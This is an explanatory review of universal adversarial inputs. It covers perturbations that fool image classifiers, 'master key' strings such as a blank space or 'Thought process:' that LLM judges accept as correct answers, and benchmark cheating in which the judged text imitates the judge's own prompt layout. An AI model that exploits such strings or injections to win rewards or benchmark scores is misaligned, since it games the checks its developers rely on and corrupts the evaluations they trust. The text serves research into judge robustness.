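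Dominant labels also appear when the search uses no photographs. In *Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation with Pseudo-semantic Prior*, Lee, Song and Son (2025) made perturbations starting from random noise, then gave one to the network DenseNet-121 as if it were a picture. The network labelled the whole pattern "safe" (the kind with a lock) and labelled pieces cut from it "brain coral", "puck" and "slot".

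### Flat boundaries

To see why the corrections for different pictures add up, let r(x) be the smallest change that alters the label of picture x. Its length is the distance from x to the decision boundary, and it meets the boundary at a right angle, so its direction gives the boundary's orientation near x.

Random noise has to be about √d times as long as r(x) to change the label, because most of its length goes in directions that don't lead towards the boundary. For ImageNet pictures, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues put the required length of noise at about 20,000, which implies that r(x) typically has a length of about 50. A universal perturbation with a length of 2,000 is thus about 40 times as long as a change made for one picture, but a tenth as long as the noise needed for the same effect.

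A universal perturbation can be shorter than random noise would have to be, because the boundaries near different pictures face in related directions. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues took the vectors r(x) of many pictures and extracted the 100 directions that best describe them. A random combination of these directions, with a length of 2,000, fooled CaffeNet on 38% of new pictures, compared with 10% for a random vector from the whole space.

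Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2017), in *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations*, turned this observation into a theorem. To keep the formulas simple they let r(x) have length 1 for every picture, so every other length is a multiple of the smallest change that fools one picture. Suppose that the boundary near each picture is flat and that all the vectors r(x) lie in a subspace of m dimensions, which means that they are all combinations of the same m directions. Then there is a vector v with

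‖v‖ ≤ √(e × m) / δ, where e ≈ 2.718,

such that for at least a share 1 − δ of pictures, either adding v or subtracting it changes the label. (If only a part of r(x) of length 1 − η lies in the subspace, the bound is larger by a factor of 1/(1 − η).)

The proof picks v at random from the subspace. A picture at distance 1 from a flat boundary crosses it when v has a component of at least 1 towards the boundary. A random vector in m dimensions spreads its length over m perpendicular directions, so its component in any one of them is typically ‖v‖/√m. A length of order √m is therefore enough for most pictures, whereas random noise in all d dimensions needs a length of order √d. If random choices of v fool a share 1 − δ of pictures on average, at least one v must fool at least that share.

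If m = 100 and d = 150,000, then √m is 10 and √d is about 387, so noise has to be about 39 times as long as the universal direction. The constants in the theorem make both lengths larger. For δ = 0.2, the bound for the universal direction is √(2.718 × 100)/0.2, or about 82. The same formula with m = d gives about 3,190 for noise, so the ratio is still about 39.

The theorem guarantees a shared direction rather than a single perturbation, because the choice between v and −v can differ from picture to picture. For example, suppose a classifier separates two classes with one flat boundary. Moving every picture in the same direction can push one class across the boundary, but it moves the other class further away, so a single perturbation can fool the classifier on at most one class. In general, either v or −v must work for at least half of the pictures the theorem covers, which is 40% of all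 pictures when δ = 0.2.

The theorem explains much about linear classifiers, whose boundaries are flat. With L classes, the vectors r(x) lie in a subspace of at most L − 1 dimensions, and L is usually far smaller than d.

The flat model explains less about deep networks. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues report that for these networks m is typically larger than the number of classes, which is 1,000 for ImageNet. With m = 1,000 and δ = 0.15, the bound is about 350. The perturbation that fooled CaffeNet on 85% of pictures was only about 40 long in these units, and the same vector was added to every picture with the same sign. The flat model is consistent with this result but does not predict it.

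### Curved boundaries

Real boundaries can bend around a picture, and the bending makes a large difference. Imagine a flat slice through the space of pictures in which the region with the correct label is a disc of radius R, and let x lie at distance 1 from the nearest edge. A sideways step, at right angles to r(x), leaves the disc after a distance of

√(R² − (R − 1)²) = √(2R − 1).

With R = 50, this is about 10. If the edge were straight, a sideways step would never cross it. The disc also has an edge on both sides, so v and −v work equally well and there is no need to choose a sign.

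The second theorem in *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations* generalises this picture. Suppose there is a subspace of m dimensions in which the boundary bends around almost every picture x with a curvature of at least κ, for all but a share β of the directions v in the subspace. (The curvature refers to the slice that contains r(x) and v.) Then a single vector v with

‖v‖ ≤ (1/κ) × √(2 ln(2/δ)/m) + 1/√κ

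changes the label of at least a share 1 − δ − β of pictures. For example, κ = 0.01, m = 100 and δ = 0.2 give 21.5 + 10, or about 31, where the flat theorem gave 82 for the same m and δ.

In this theorem, the boundaries near different images may face unrelated directions, as long as they share directions in which they bend. A larger shared subspace makes the bound smaller, whereas in the flat case it makes the bound larger. A random vector in many dimensions is nearly perpendicular to r(x), so it is unlikely to lead far away from the boundary.

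Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested whether deep networks meet the condition. They used LeNet, a small network, and CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. They computed the directions in which the boundary bends most on average around 100 pictures. The boundary also bent in these directions around most pictures not used in the calculation. Random vectors made from these directions fooled the network on nearly 85% of new pictures, although they were only a fifth as long as the noise needed to fool it on most pictures. The original search did about as well but needed at least 2,000 pictures. Random vectors made from the directions of r(x), which are the directions to use under the flat model, fooled the network less often.

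The evidence for larger networks is more limited. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues plotted slices of CaffeNet's decision boundary and found that it was strongly curved along a universal perturbation from the original search but almost flat along random directions. The original search had found such curved directions without taking curvature into account. The large number of these directions may also explain why fine-tuning a network on perturbed images had helped so little.

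### The perturbation as a feature

In *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations*, Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020) proposed that the network responds to the perturbation as the picture and to the photograph as noise, whereas people see a photograph with a little noise on it. This explanation does not refer to decision boundaries.

They based this on the scores that a classifier computes, one per class, before it picks a label. They gave the network VGG-19 a photograph, a perturbation and the sum of the two, and measured the correlations between the three lists of scores. A correlation of 1 means that two lists rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means that they are unrelated.

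To check the method, they added together 1,000 pairs of ordinary photographs. In 445 pairs, the classifier gave the sum the same label as one of its two photographs, and in 96% of those it was the photograph whose scores correlated more strongly with the sum's scores. When they added moderate random noise to a photograph, the scores before and after had a correlation of 0.91, so the photograph clearly dominated the noise.

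Zhang, Benz and colleagues made a universal perturbation that pushes pictures towards the label "sea lion". When they added it to a photograph, the classifier's scores followed its scores for the perturbation alone, and their correlation with its scores for the original photograph was close to zero. A universal perturbation with no chosen label also influenced the scores more than the photograph did, though less strongly. A perturbation made for that one photograph also changed the label, but the classifier's scores for that perturbation alone had little to do with its scores for the perturbed photograph, much as with noise. Most of this analysis rests on a single photograph and one target label, with further cases in the paper's supplement.

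If photographs only serve as background noise when making a perturbation, almost any collection of them should work. To test this, Zhang, Benz and colleagues used ImageNet and three other image collections, including one of scenes and places, to make perturbations for eight target labels. On GoogLeNet, the perturbations made from ImageNet pushed an average of 59.9% of ImageNet test images to the target label, and those made from the other collections pushed 58.9% to 60.0%. Perturbations made from plain white images or random noise worked less well.

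The features seem to be specific to a network or a family of networks. The sea-lion perturbation made on AlexNet changed GoogLeNet's label for 54.8% of pictures, but GoogLeNet classified only 0.01% of them as sea lions. More of the effect transferred between the similar VGG networks. With the perturbation made on VGG-19, VGG-16 classified 44.5% of pictures as sea lions. With the one made on VGG-16, VGG-19 classified 13.7% as sea lions.

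### What separates the two accounts

Both accounts could be true, since one describes the shape of the regions around pictures and the other describes what a network computes from the perturbation. But they lead to different expectations.

The feature account explains dominant labels better than the curvature theorem, which predicts that most labels will change but not what they will change to. If the network responds to a perturbation as it would to a picture of a safe, it should classify most perturbed images as safes.

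The LeNet experiment favours the curvature account over the feature account. Its vectors were random, so each vector was as likely to be drawn as its negative. An average fooling rate of 85% is possible only if most of the negatives work too. We would expect this if the boundary bends around the image on both sides. The feature account gives no reason to expect it, because the negative of a sea-lion pattern need not resemble anything. A direct test on a larger network would be to subtract a perturbation like the sea-lion one from photographs instead of adding it.

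The success with other collections of photographs is weaker evidence because the curvature account could predict it too: boundaries may bend in the same directions around photographs of all kinds. The poor results with white images and random noise count somewhat against the idea that photographs are only noise to the perturbation.

The correlations are harder to explain by curvature. The theorem does not imply that a universal perturbation, unlike one made for a single photograph, should produce meaningful scores by itself. But Zhang, Benz and colleagues measured this on VGG-19, while the main test of curvature used the much smaller LeNet, so different mechanisms may matter in different networks.

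### Newer vision models

The networks of 2016 were all convolutional, meaning they apply small filters across the picture. Many later models are vision transformers, which cut the picture into patches and learn which patches to relate to one another. Early tests suggested that this design helped mainly against perturbations made on other models. In *Adversarial Robustness Comparison of Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer to CNNs* (2021), transformers resisted such perturbations much better than convolutional networks did, but perturbations made on the attacked model itself succeeded about 90% of the time against both designs. *FG-UAP* (2022) reported fooling rates of 83.5% to 92.5% on three transformers and of 95.4% and 96.4% on two convolutional networks.

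In *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision*, Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy (2025) ran a broader comparison, mostly of models trained on unlabelled images. They applied 16 variants of universal attack to each model and recorded how many ImageNet images it still labelled correctly. The table shows five of the models. DINO and MoCoV3 are training methods that need no labels, ResNet-50 is a convolutional network and ViT-B is a transformer.

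| Model | No perturbation | Method of 2016 | FG-UAP | Average of 16 variants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, trained with labels | 76.1% | 13.7% | 1.9% | 38.0% |
| ResNet-50, DINO | 75.3% | 15.2% | 2.3% | 41.9% |
| ResNet-50, MoCoV3 | 74.6% | 24.3% | 3.1% | 47.8% |
| ViT-B, DINO | 78.0% | 8.5% | 6.8% | 48.2% |
| ViT-B, MoCoV3 | 76.7% | 2.2% | 1.4% | 40.3% |

These accuracies give a lower bound on the fooling rate, because every image that goes from a right label to a wrong one has changed its label. The 2016 method must therefore have fooled the DINO transformer on at least 69.5% of images and the MoCoV3 transformer on at least 74.5%.

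The averages in the last column make the models look much safer than they are, because they include several attacks that were designed for convolutional networks and had almost no effect on the transformers. One left the DINO transformer at 77.5% accuracy, half a percentage point below normal. An attacker would choose the attack that works best, so the lowest figure in each row matters more than the average.

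For the same reason, one failed search is poor evidence that a model is safe. Lee and colleagues' method fools ConvNeXt-B, a recent convolutional network, on 86.6% of images but the transformer DeiT3 on only 9.5%, even when it makes the perturbation on DeiT3 itself. Lee and colleagues think this is because their method was designed for convolutional networks. The high fooling rates in *FG-UAP* on earlier DeiT transformers suggest that they are right.

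The weakness also tends to persist when developers adapt a model to a new task. Çağatan and colleagues fine-tuned eight ResNet-50 models on other image datasets and compared how much accuracy each one lost to attacks before and after. The models that lost the most to universal perturbations before fine-tuning generally also lost the most afterward, with a rank correlation of 0.88. For attacks made separately for each image, the correlation was only 0.12. Eight models are a small sample, but a product built on a pretrained model may well inherit this weakness.

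Perturbations made on transformers also fool older convolutional networks to some extent. Zhang, Xu and colleagues made perturbations on four transformers, and these fooled five convolutional networks on 39.5% to 54.6% of images on average. Recent work also targets models other than classifiers. *X-Transfer Attacks* (2025) seeks single perturbations that work on many models that match images with text, and *LAMP* (2026) seeks perturbations for models that read several images at once.

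## Which answers do judge models reward whatever the question is?

Some LLM judges mark a single blank space as a correct answer to most of the maths problems in a test set, even though they have the reference answer to compare it with.

### Ten responses without an answer

Zhao and colleagues found the first master keys by accident. A model they were training on a judge's verdicts began to answer nearly every question with "Thought process:", and the judge kept marking this correct. They then tested ten such responses on many judges that answer YES or NO. Four are symbols: a space, a full stop, a comma and a colon. The other six are phrases that might open a solution: "Thought process:", "Let's solve this problem step by step.", "Solution", and the words for "solution" in Chinese, Japanese and Spanish.

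The questions came from five test sets. Multi-subject RLVR (6,000 questions) and NaturalReasoning (5,000) cover many subjects. GSM8K (1,319 school arithmetic problems), MATH (5,000 harder school problems) and AIME (933 competition problems) cover only mathematics. All general-purpose models received the same prompt, with an instruction to output NO if the solution is unclear, incomplete or ambiguous. Specialised judges, fine-tuned for marking, received their usual prompts.

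Zhao and colleagues tested twelve judges. Two were their own Master-RMs, which they had trained to reject such responses. Neither accepted any key for more than 5.4% of the questions in any set. The table shows the other ten judges. The average covers all keys and test sets, and the worst case is the highest acceptance rate for one key on one set. The last column gives each judge's accuracy on VerifyBench, a public collection of ordinary right and wrong answers.

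| Judge | Average | Worst case | Key and test set of the worst case | Accuracy on ordinary answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% | blank space, AIME | 92.5% |
| LLaMA3-8B | 76.9% | 92.0% | blank space, AIME | 80.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% | "Thought process:", GSM8K; "Solution", AIME | 94.3% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% | "Let's solve this problem step by step.", GSM8K | 94.2% |
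| Omni-Judge (specialised) | 14.3% | 54.1% | "Thought process:", Multi-subject | 80.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% | "Solution", MATH | 89.1% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% | blank space, MATH | 95.0% |
| General-Verifier (specialised) | 9.7% | 87.0% | "Thought process:", AIME | 67.7% |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% | "Let's solve this problem step by step.", GSM8K | 95.7% |
| Multi-sub RM (specialised) | 1.1% | 11.5% | blank space, NaturalReasoning | 95.0% |

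A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers is a poor predictor of how often it accepts the keys. Qwen2.5-72B, o1 and Multi-sub RM all mark 94% to 96% of the VerifyBench answers correctly, but on average they accept a key for 66.8%, 6.0% and 1.1% of questions, respectively.

The averages can mislead too, because they depend on which keys the testers chose. General-Verifier accepts a blank space for 26.7% to 66.8% of the questions in four of the sets, and its 50.5% on AIME is within that range. It accepts "Thought process:" for 17.3% to 87.0%. None of the other eight keys passes for more than 8.3% in any set, so a test using only those eight would have made the judge look almost immune.

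How often a judge accepts a key depends on the type of question as well as the key. Claude 4 Sonnet accepts the average key for 0.7% of the multi-subject questions and 28.2% of the AIME problems, while GPT-4o accepts it for 10.4% of the multi-subject questions, 21.5% of GSM8K and only 3.6% of AIME. A judge that rejects the keys on one type of question may therefore still accept them on another.

### Small changes of wording

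Keys with the same meaning can have very different acceptance rates. On GSM8K, GPT-4o accepts "Solution" for 40.1% of the problems, the Chinese word for it for 25.0%, the Spanish word for 1.9% and the Japanese word for 0.5%.

Zhao and colleagues also searched 1.5 million short texts for new keys, choosing some whose embeddings were close to those of the English keys. GPT-4o accepted "Let's do this step by step." for 50.0% of the GSM8K problems. It accepted "Solution:" for 36.6%, but "The solution" for only 7.6%. Even "mental process", an unlikely response to an arithmetic problem, passed for 16.1%. Blocking the ten known keys would therefore leave many similar ones that still work.

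### Larger judges are not reliably safer

Zhao and colleagues compared seven sizes of Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The smallest model accepted the keys least often. The acceptance rate was much higher at 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, low at 7 and 14 billion, and higher again at 32 and 72 billion.

The smallest model's low rate doesn't show that it judges well, because its agreement with GPT-4o on ordinary answers was little better than chance. Cohen's kappa was 0.10, on a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Gupta and Joshi report a less extreme example of the same trade-off in the reward model AceMath-7B-RM, which accepted only 2.0% of incorrect responses in one test but rejected 39.2% of correct ones.

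Every Qwen2.5 model with at least 1.5 billion parameters had a kappa of at least 0.81, so this measure of agreement barely reflects the rise and fall in accepted keys. That pattern may be specific to Qwen2.5, since the LLaMA3 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters both accepted the keys for more than three quarters of the questions.

### Searching for strings that a model might write

Ten hand-picked keys show that universal inputs exist, but not how common they are. Li, Wu and Liu (2025) searched automatically for more keys in *AdvJudge-Zero*, accepted at NeurIPS 2026. They wanted strings that a policy might plausibly write during training, since a policy can earn undeserved rewards only with strings it produces.

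Before a judge outputs its verdict, it computes a score z for every possible next word. Li and colleagues use the difference

F = z(No) − z(Yes).

The judge rejects the response if F is positive and accepts it if F is negative. The search draws its candidates from continuations to which the model itself assigns a high probability after a question. Each candidate is up to seven tokens (words or pieces of words) long. The search keeps the candidates that make F negative when they replace the response, and ranks them by the number of questions on which they do so.

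To check that the strings are natural, Li and colleagues measured their perplexity, which describes how much a text surprises a language model. For a string of n tokens a1, …, an after a text X, it is

PPL = exp[−(1/n) × Σ log p(ai given X and the earlier tokens)].

A perplexity of 100 means that each token was, on average, as surprising as one picked from 100 equally likely tokens. For each question, the lowest perplexity of any string in the pool was between about 1 and 100. Strings from an older method, which follows the model's gradients and ignores naturalness, had perplexities between a million and 100 million.

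This comparison covers only the most natural string for each question, and the others in the pools are odder. In a set of 265 strings found on Llama models, about 44% imitate the markers that separate chat turns.

### Coverage by hundreds of strings

Li and colleagues tested six general-purpose judges on four of the question sets. They took questions where the judge had correctly rejected a wrong answer and replaced that answer with each string in turn. A question counted if at least one string changed the verdict to YES, so the results measure the whole pool's coverage. Each table cell gives the pool's coverage first, then that of Zhao and colleagues' ten keys.

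| Judge | AIME | MATH | GSM8K | Multi-subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 100% / 87.3% | 100% / 89.3% | 100% / 97.9% | 100% / 83.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.3% / 37.4% | 99.9% / 55.1% | 100.0% / 93.0% | 79.5% / 13.8% |
| Qwen3-30B | 100% / 81.8% | 100% / 82.9% | 100% / 98.3% | 100% / 79.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 100% / 86.1% | 99.8% / 75.2% | 69.3% / 99.2% | 93.3% / 28.2% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 99.3% / 41.6% | 99.9% / 60.7% | 99.9% / 92.2% | 100% / 76.7% |
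| Llama-3.3-70B | 93.4% / 32.7% | 99.9% / 68.0% | 99.6% / 98.7% | 95.8% / 45.6% |

The pools cover more than 90% of the questions in 22 of the 24 cases. The ten keys do so in only six, all of them on GSM8K. There they cover 96.5% on average, slightly more than the pools' 94.8%.

The comparison is uneven, however, because the pools are much larger than Zhao and colleagues' set of ten keys. For Llama-3.3-70B on MATH, the pool contains 936 strings. The string that succeeded most often in the search covers 32.7% of the test questions, the top ten cover 61.5% and the top 70 cover 71.0%. Zhao and colleagues' ten hand-picked keys cover 68.0%, more than the top ten strings from the search.

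The top strings overlap heavily in the questions they work for. Ten independent strings that each worked for 32.7% of questions would together cover 98%. Choosing strings greedily, as Paik and Hwang did for faces, might therefore find a better ten than ranking them by individual success.

For the remaining 29% of the questions, the strings that fool the judge work on few other questions. Together, the 936 strings cover nearly all the questions, so for almost every question there is some short string that the judge wrongly accepts. This is more relevant to the soundness error, where the attacker may pick a different input for each question, than to universal inputs.

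Some single strings also change the verdict on most questions. Across the judges and question sets, the median string from the search changed the verdict on 30.3% of questions, and a tenth of the strings changed it on more than 80.7%. Qwen3-30B accepted the word "Okay" followed by a comma as a correct answer to 65% of AIME, 85% of MATH, 87% of GSM8K and 50% of the multi-subject questions. The same judge accepted at least 99.9% of correct answers and at most 2% of ordinary wrong ones, so a normal test would not have revealed the problem.

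On average, 36.8% of the strings worked on at least two of the four question sets, and 10.0% worked on all four.

### Ordinary words and chat markers

Judges can have a high false positive rate for different reasons. Li and colleagues took strings found on other model families and removed every one that contained a special marker, the name of a chat role, a reference to the answer or a verdict such as "yes". This reduced the share of questions the strings covered from 98.3% to 94.5% for Qwen3-30B and from 30.4% to 1.4% for Omni-Judge. Qwen3-30B evidently accepts a lot of ordinary text, while Omni-Judge is mainly vulnerable to text that imitates the format of a chat or a verdict.

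A search of this kind can also count correct answers as attacks. When Li and colleagues ran it directly on Omni-Judge, they found 526 strings that the judge accepted, but 491 contained the reference answer to one of the test questions. Each of the other 35 worked for only one question. The strings that Omni-Judge wrongly accepts on many questions came from searches on other models.

### Why do two studies of the same keys disagree?

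Zhao and colleagues found that Omni-Judge and General-Verifier accept some of the ten keys for a large share of questions, but Li and colleagues tested the same keys on both judges and found almost no errors. The table compares the best single key in the first study with the coverage of all ten keys in the second.

| Test set | Omni-Judge, best key (Zhao) | Omni-Judge, ten keys (Li) | General-Verifier, best key (Zhao) | General-Verifier, ten keys (Li) |
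|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-subject | 54.1% | 0.34% | 26.7% | 0.02% |
| GSM8K | 24.9% | 0.00% | 53.4% | 0.00% |
| MATH | 49.4% | 0.01% | 66.8% | 0.00% |
| AIME | 13.9% | 0.00% | 87.0% | 0.00% |

Under the same conditions, ten keys together would cover at least as many questions as the best one alone. *AdvJudge-Zero* does not explain the gap.

The choice of questions cannot account for it. Li and colleagues used at least 887 of the 933 AIME problems, so they left out at most 46. In the earlier study, General-Verifier accepted "Thought process:" for about 812 of the 933, and at least 766 of those must be among the problems Li and colleagues used.

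A more likely cause is how the two groups read the verdict. General-Verifier is normally prompted to reason step by step before giving its decision, and Omni-Judge normally fills in a report that begins with the student's final answer and gives the verdict afterwards. But Li and colleagues compared the scores for "yes" and "no" at the first word of the output. They checked that this shortcut gives the right verdict, but only on general-purpose models that had been told to answer with one word.

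If the shortcut skips the written reasoning, it also skips any mistakes the judge would make there. In a separate experiment, Li and colleagues let General-Verifier write out its reasoning. When a response contained no answer, the judge sometimes made one up and then approved it. The same could easily happen with "Thought process:".

Zhao and colleagues found a large effect of this kind in another judge. When Qwen2.5-7B reasoned before each verdict and they took the majority of five verdicts, its average rate on GSM8K rose from 12.8% to 87.6%. The same procedure lowered LLaMA3-8B's rate on MATH from 85.6% to 42.5%, so the effect can go in either direction. Running Omni-Judge and General-Verifier both ways on the same questions would settle the matter.

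A third study found a similar disagreement about Qwen2.5-7B. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) reports that this judge accepted "Thought process:" for 86% of 471 maths problems. Zhao and colleagues' highest rate for the same judge and key was 24.2%. The studies used different problems and may have used different prompts. An acceptance rate therefore depends on the whole set-up, including the prompt, the questions and the way of reading the verdict, and may not hold in another.

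### Strings added to a wrong answer

Li and colleagues also gave the judges wrong answers, each in a plausible sentence with one string added at the end. This test is more realistic because a policy will often write an attempted solution. Without an added string, the judges accepted at most 2% of these answers.

The added strings covered far fewer questions than strings that replaced the whole response. On average across the four question sets, the added strings covered 58.1% of questions for Omni-Judge, 27.5% for Llama-3.2-3B, 23.0% for Qwen3-30B, 8.0% for both Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-4B, 3.5% for Qwen2.5-7B, and 0% for both Multi-sub RM and Master-RM.

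Most of these tests used only 50 questions from each set, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. The figures still measure coverage by a whole pool of strings, between 344 and about 830 per judge, and no single added string can do better than the pool that contains it.

Both Li and colleagues and Gupta and Joshi treat the results for replaced responses as an upper bound. This holds for the averages, but not for Omni-Judge on the multi-subject questions, where the added strings covered 70.0% and the replacements covered 49.5%. A string may be more effective when it follows something that looks like an answer.

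### Judges that give scores

Many judges and reward models output a score instead of YES or NO. Raina, Liusie and Gales (2024) studied attacks on judges of this kind in *Is LLM-as-a-Judge Robust?*. According to Zhao and colleagues, they found that adding simple universal phrases to poor responses makes a judge much more likely to favour them. This differs from the search in *AdvJudge-Zero* mainly in who supplies the text, since Raina and colleagues considered an outside attacker, while Li and colleagues considered a policy that comes to exploit a judge's weaknesses without intent to deceive.

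Li and colleagues also tried their strings on LMUnit, a reward model with 70 billion parameters that scores responses from 1 to 5. They had found the strings on Llama-3.2-3B, a much smaller judge that outputs YES or NO. They report that 80.9% of bad responses scored 4 or 5 with a string inserted, compared with 37.7% without one. The 80.9% figure is an average over the best string of each length from two to seven tokens, so it doesn't show how often a typical string succeeds.

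The six rates also have an arithmetic problem. Each should be a whole percentage because it is a share of 100 responses, but three are 64.5%, 74.1% and 83.3%. All six equal 20 divided by the number of strings tested at that length. For example, 27 strings had two tokens, and 20/27 is 74.1%. For four-token strings, the results list more successes (33) than strings tested (20). The baseline percentages don't fit 100 responses either, but they would fit 53 responses, 20 of which had a high score.

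The reported average score, which rose from 2.68 to 4.16, may be more reliable. The increase suggests that strings found on a small judge can raise the scores of a much larger reward model. But because the counts are inconsistent, 80.9% is not a dependable estimate of how often this happens.

### Judges that compare two replies

Public leaderboards often use a judge to compare a model's reply with a reference reply to the same instruction. The target is then the instruction and the reference reply, and accepting a reply means preferring it to the reference.

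In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) tested "null models", programs that return the same text whatever the instruction is. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark with 805 instructions, a version of GPT-4 compared this text with GPT-4's replies.

Texts that merely praised themselves or asked the judge to pick them won less than 1% of the comparisons. A text that imitated the layout of the judge's prompt gave the null model a win rate of 76.8%. It contained a fake instruction and two empty replies, which the judge treated as the real instruction and replies. Zheng and colleagues then used ten instructions from a different collection to search for a prefix that would strengthen the effect, and the win rate rose to 86.5%. The best verified entry from a real model at the time had a win rate of 57.5%.

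These are length-controlled win rates, which correct for judges' preference for long replies. The correction was meant to make cheating harder, but it helped the null model because its text was short. Without the correction, the null model's win rates were 59.5% and 76.9%.

The method also worked on two other benchmarks. On Arena-Hard-Auto, which compares replies, the null model had a win rate of 83.0%, about the same as the best real model. On MT-Bench, where the judge rates each reply from 1 to 10, the null model scored 9.55 and the best real model scored 8.96.

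The null model's texts exploit a different weakness from master keys. They must closely fit the layout of the judge's prompt, which a master key such as a colon does not depend on, and Zheng and colleagues wrote a separate version for each benchmark. Their method is a form of prompt injection, in which text inside the material to be judged passes for part of the judge's instructions. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 45 studies, lists another prompt injection from 2024 that makes a judge select the attacker's chosen reply.

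The null model also exploited a simpler bias. Once the judge had been led to see two empty replies, it tended to pick the first. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (2026) tests for this bias directly by giving a judge two identical replies. In its study of 102 items, the judging passed all the tests with identical replies but failed both strict tests of whether the verdicts were useful, so a judge can lack this bias and still judge poorly.

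Harmless phrases can also change which of two replies a judge model prefers. Zhao and colleagues cite a 2025 study of large reasoning models in which placing the words "wait, let me think about it" between two replies noticeably increased the preference for the second.

### Judges released in 2026

Most of the judges in these studies are from 2024 or 2025. An exception is Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model from 2026. Lyu and colleagues tested it and six other open judges on one string from each of 14 families, including symbols, gibberish, openers and bare claims that the answer is correct. The 2026 model accepted essentially only one of the 14 strings.

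That is a clear improvement on Qwen2.5-7B, which accepted a lone opening brace for 69% of the problems and "Thought process:" for 86%. But 14 fixed strings are a weak test of a new judge. Lyu and colleagues found that the acceptance rates of strings in the same family can differ from the family's average by up to 67 percentage points. A search on the new model itself, like the one in *AdvJudge-Zero*, would be more informative.

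A judge does not have to be new or large to reject these strings reliably. The specialised judge xVerify, with half a billion parameters, accepted each of the 14 strings for at most 0.4% of the problems and was also accurate on ordinary answers. Fine-tuning a judge for accuracy does not necessarily make it safer. R1-Distill-Verifier, a fine-tuned version of a DeepSeek model, is more accurate than the original on ordinary answers (97.9% compared with 93.3%), but it accepted the opening brace for 63% of the problems, compared with 13% for the original.

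Evidence on proprietary models is older. Li and colleagues tested only open judges, as did Lyu and colleagues. The newest proprietary judge in Zhao and colleagues' study is a May 2025 version of Claude 4 Sonnet. Its rates, like those of GPT-4o and o1, may be a poor guide to the leading models of late 2026.

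## How can the breadth of what a verifier accepts be measured?

A verifier can make no mistakes on the test samples and still accept half of all possible inputs, like the classifier with one feature and a boundary at 0.5. Adding features doesn't necessarily reduce this fraction. If a classifier uses only the first of 100 features because that one already separates the samples, it still accepts half.

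A verifier's false positive rate applies only to the kind of input it was tested on. Researchers have used several other measures, and each depends on its own assumptions about where the inputs come from.

### The volume of an acceptance region

Zhao, Asghar and Kaafar scale every feature to lie between 0 and 1, so the possible inputs with n features fill an n-dimensional cube with a volume of 1. The volume of a target's acceptance region is then the probability that the verifier accepts a point drawn uniformly from the cube:

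Vol(t) = P over uniform random w of V(t, w) = 1.

For most classifiers nobody can calculate this exactly, but the share of random points that the classifier accepts is a good estimate.

If one person's samples span at most half the range of each of n features, they occupy at most 1/2^n of the cube's volume. For a face matcher with 512 features, the average share was about 6 × 10^−98. A classifier that accepted only inputs like the owner's would almost never accept a random point in the cube.

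Zhao, Asghar and Kaafar tested reconstructions of four biometric systems, which recognise people by their gait (30 users), touchscreen swipes (35), faces (100) or voices (118). For each system they trained four types of classifier: a linear support vector machine (SVM), which separates the owner from other people with a flat boundary; a radial SVM, which can use a curved one; a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees; and a deep neural network. They trained a separate classifier for each user and tested each one on a million random vectors.

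Each cell of the table gives the false positive rate first, then the average volume. The thresholds are set at the equal error rate, where false acceptances and false rejections are about equally common.

| System | Linear SVM | Radial SVM | Random forest | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gait | 0.160 / 0.24 | 0.140 / 0.18 | 0.09 / 0.03 | 0.215 / 0.20 |
| Touch | 0.325 / 0.49 | 0.265 / 0.41 | 0.21 / 0.23 | 0.325 / 0.30 |
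| Face | 0.050 / 0.15 | 0.040 / 0.01 | 0.03 / 0.78 | 0.095 / 0.10 |
| Voice | 0.030 / 0.08 | 0.020 / 0.00 | 0.04 / 0.01 | 0.115 / 0.08 |

The volume is larger than the false positive rate in nine of the 16 systems, though in some cases only slightly. The most extreme case is the random forest for faces, which accepts 3% of other people's samples but 78% of random vectors, so an attacker who can submit vectors needs fewer than two attempts on average. The random forest for voices has a similar false positive rate (4%) but accepts only 1% of random vectors.

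A stricter threshold doesn't reliably shrink the volume of inputs a verifier accepts. The volume fell sharply only for the random forests, and it hardly changed for both kinds of SVM and some of the neural networks.

Averages over users can also be misleading. In the random forest for voices, one user's classifier accepted nearly every random vector, and two others accepted about 50% and 30%. These three users out of 118 would account for nearly all of the 1% average.

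An attacker can use random vectors only if the system takes feature vectors directly as input. To test the more usual case, in which the attacker submits an image, Zhao, Asghar and Kaafar made 100,000 images of random pixels and computed their face embeddings. The random forest accepted 2% of these images, compared with 78% of the random vectors, while the radial SVM accepted 9% of the images and 1% of the vectors. The embeddings of the images span only about 5 × 10^−390 of the cube, so a test with random vectors would almost never sample that region. (This fraction is less extreme than it looks, because a 512-dimensional box with sides just over 0.17 long has the same volume.) A small accepted volume is therefore no evidence that a system will reject random images.

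### From volume to universal inputs

The average of Vol(t) over all targets equals the average of AR(w) over uniform random inputs, because both are the share of all pairs of target and input that the verifier accepts. The highest acceptance rate is at least as large as the average one, so

WAP ≥ average over t of Vol(t).

For the random forest for faces, a random vector passes for about 78% of the 100 users on average, even though each user has a separately trained classifier. At least one vector must therefore pass for that share of users or more, and no search is needed to find a strong universal input.

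A system can have a universal input even when its acceptance volumes are tiny. For example, a group of faces could all have embeddings with a cosine similarity of 0.3 to one point. With 512 dimensions and a threshold of 0.3, that point matches every face in the group, although a random direction matches a given face only about twice in a trillion draws.

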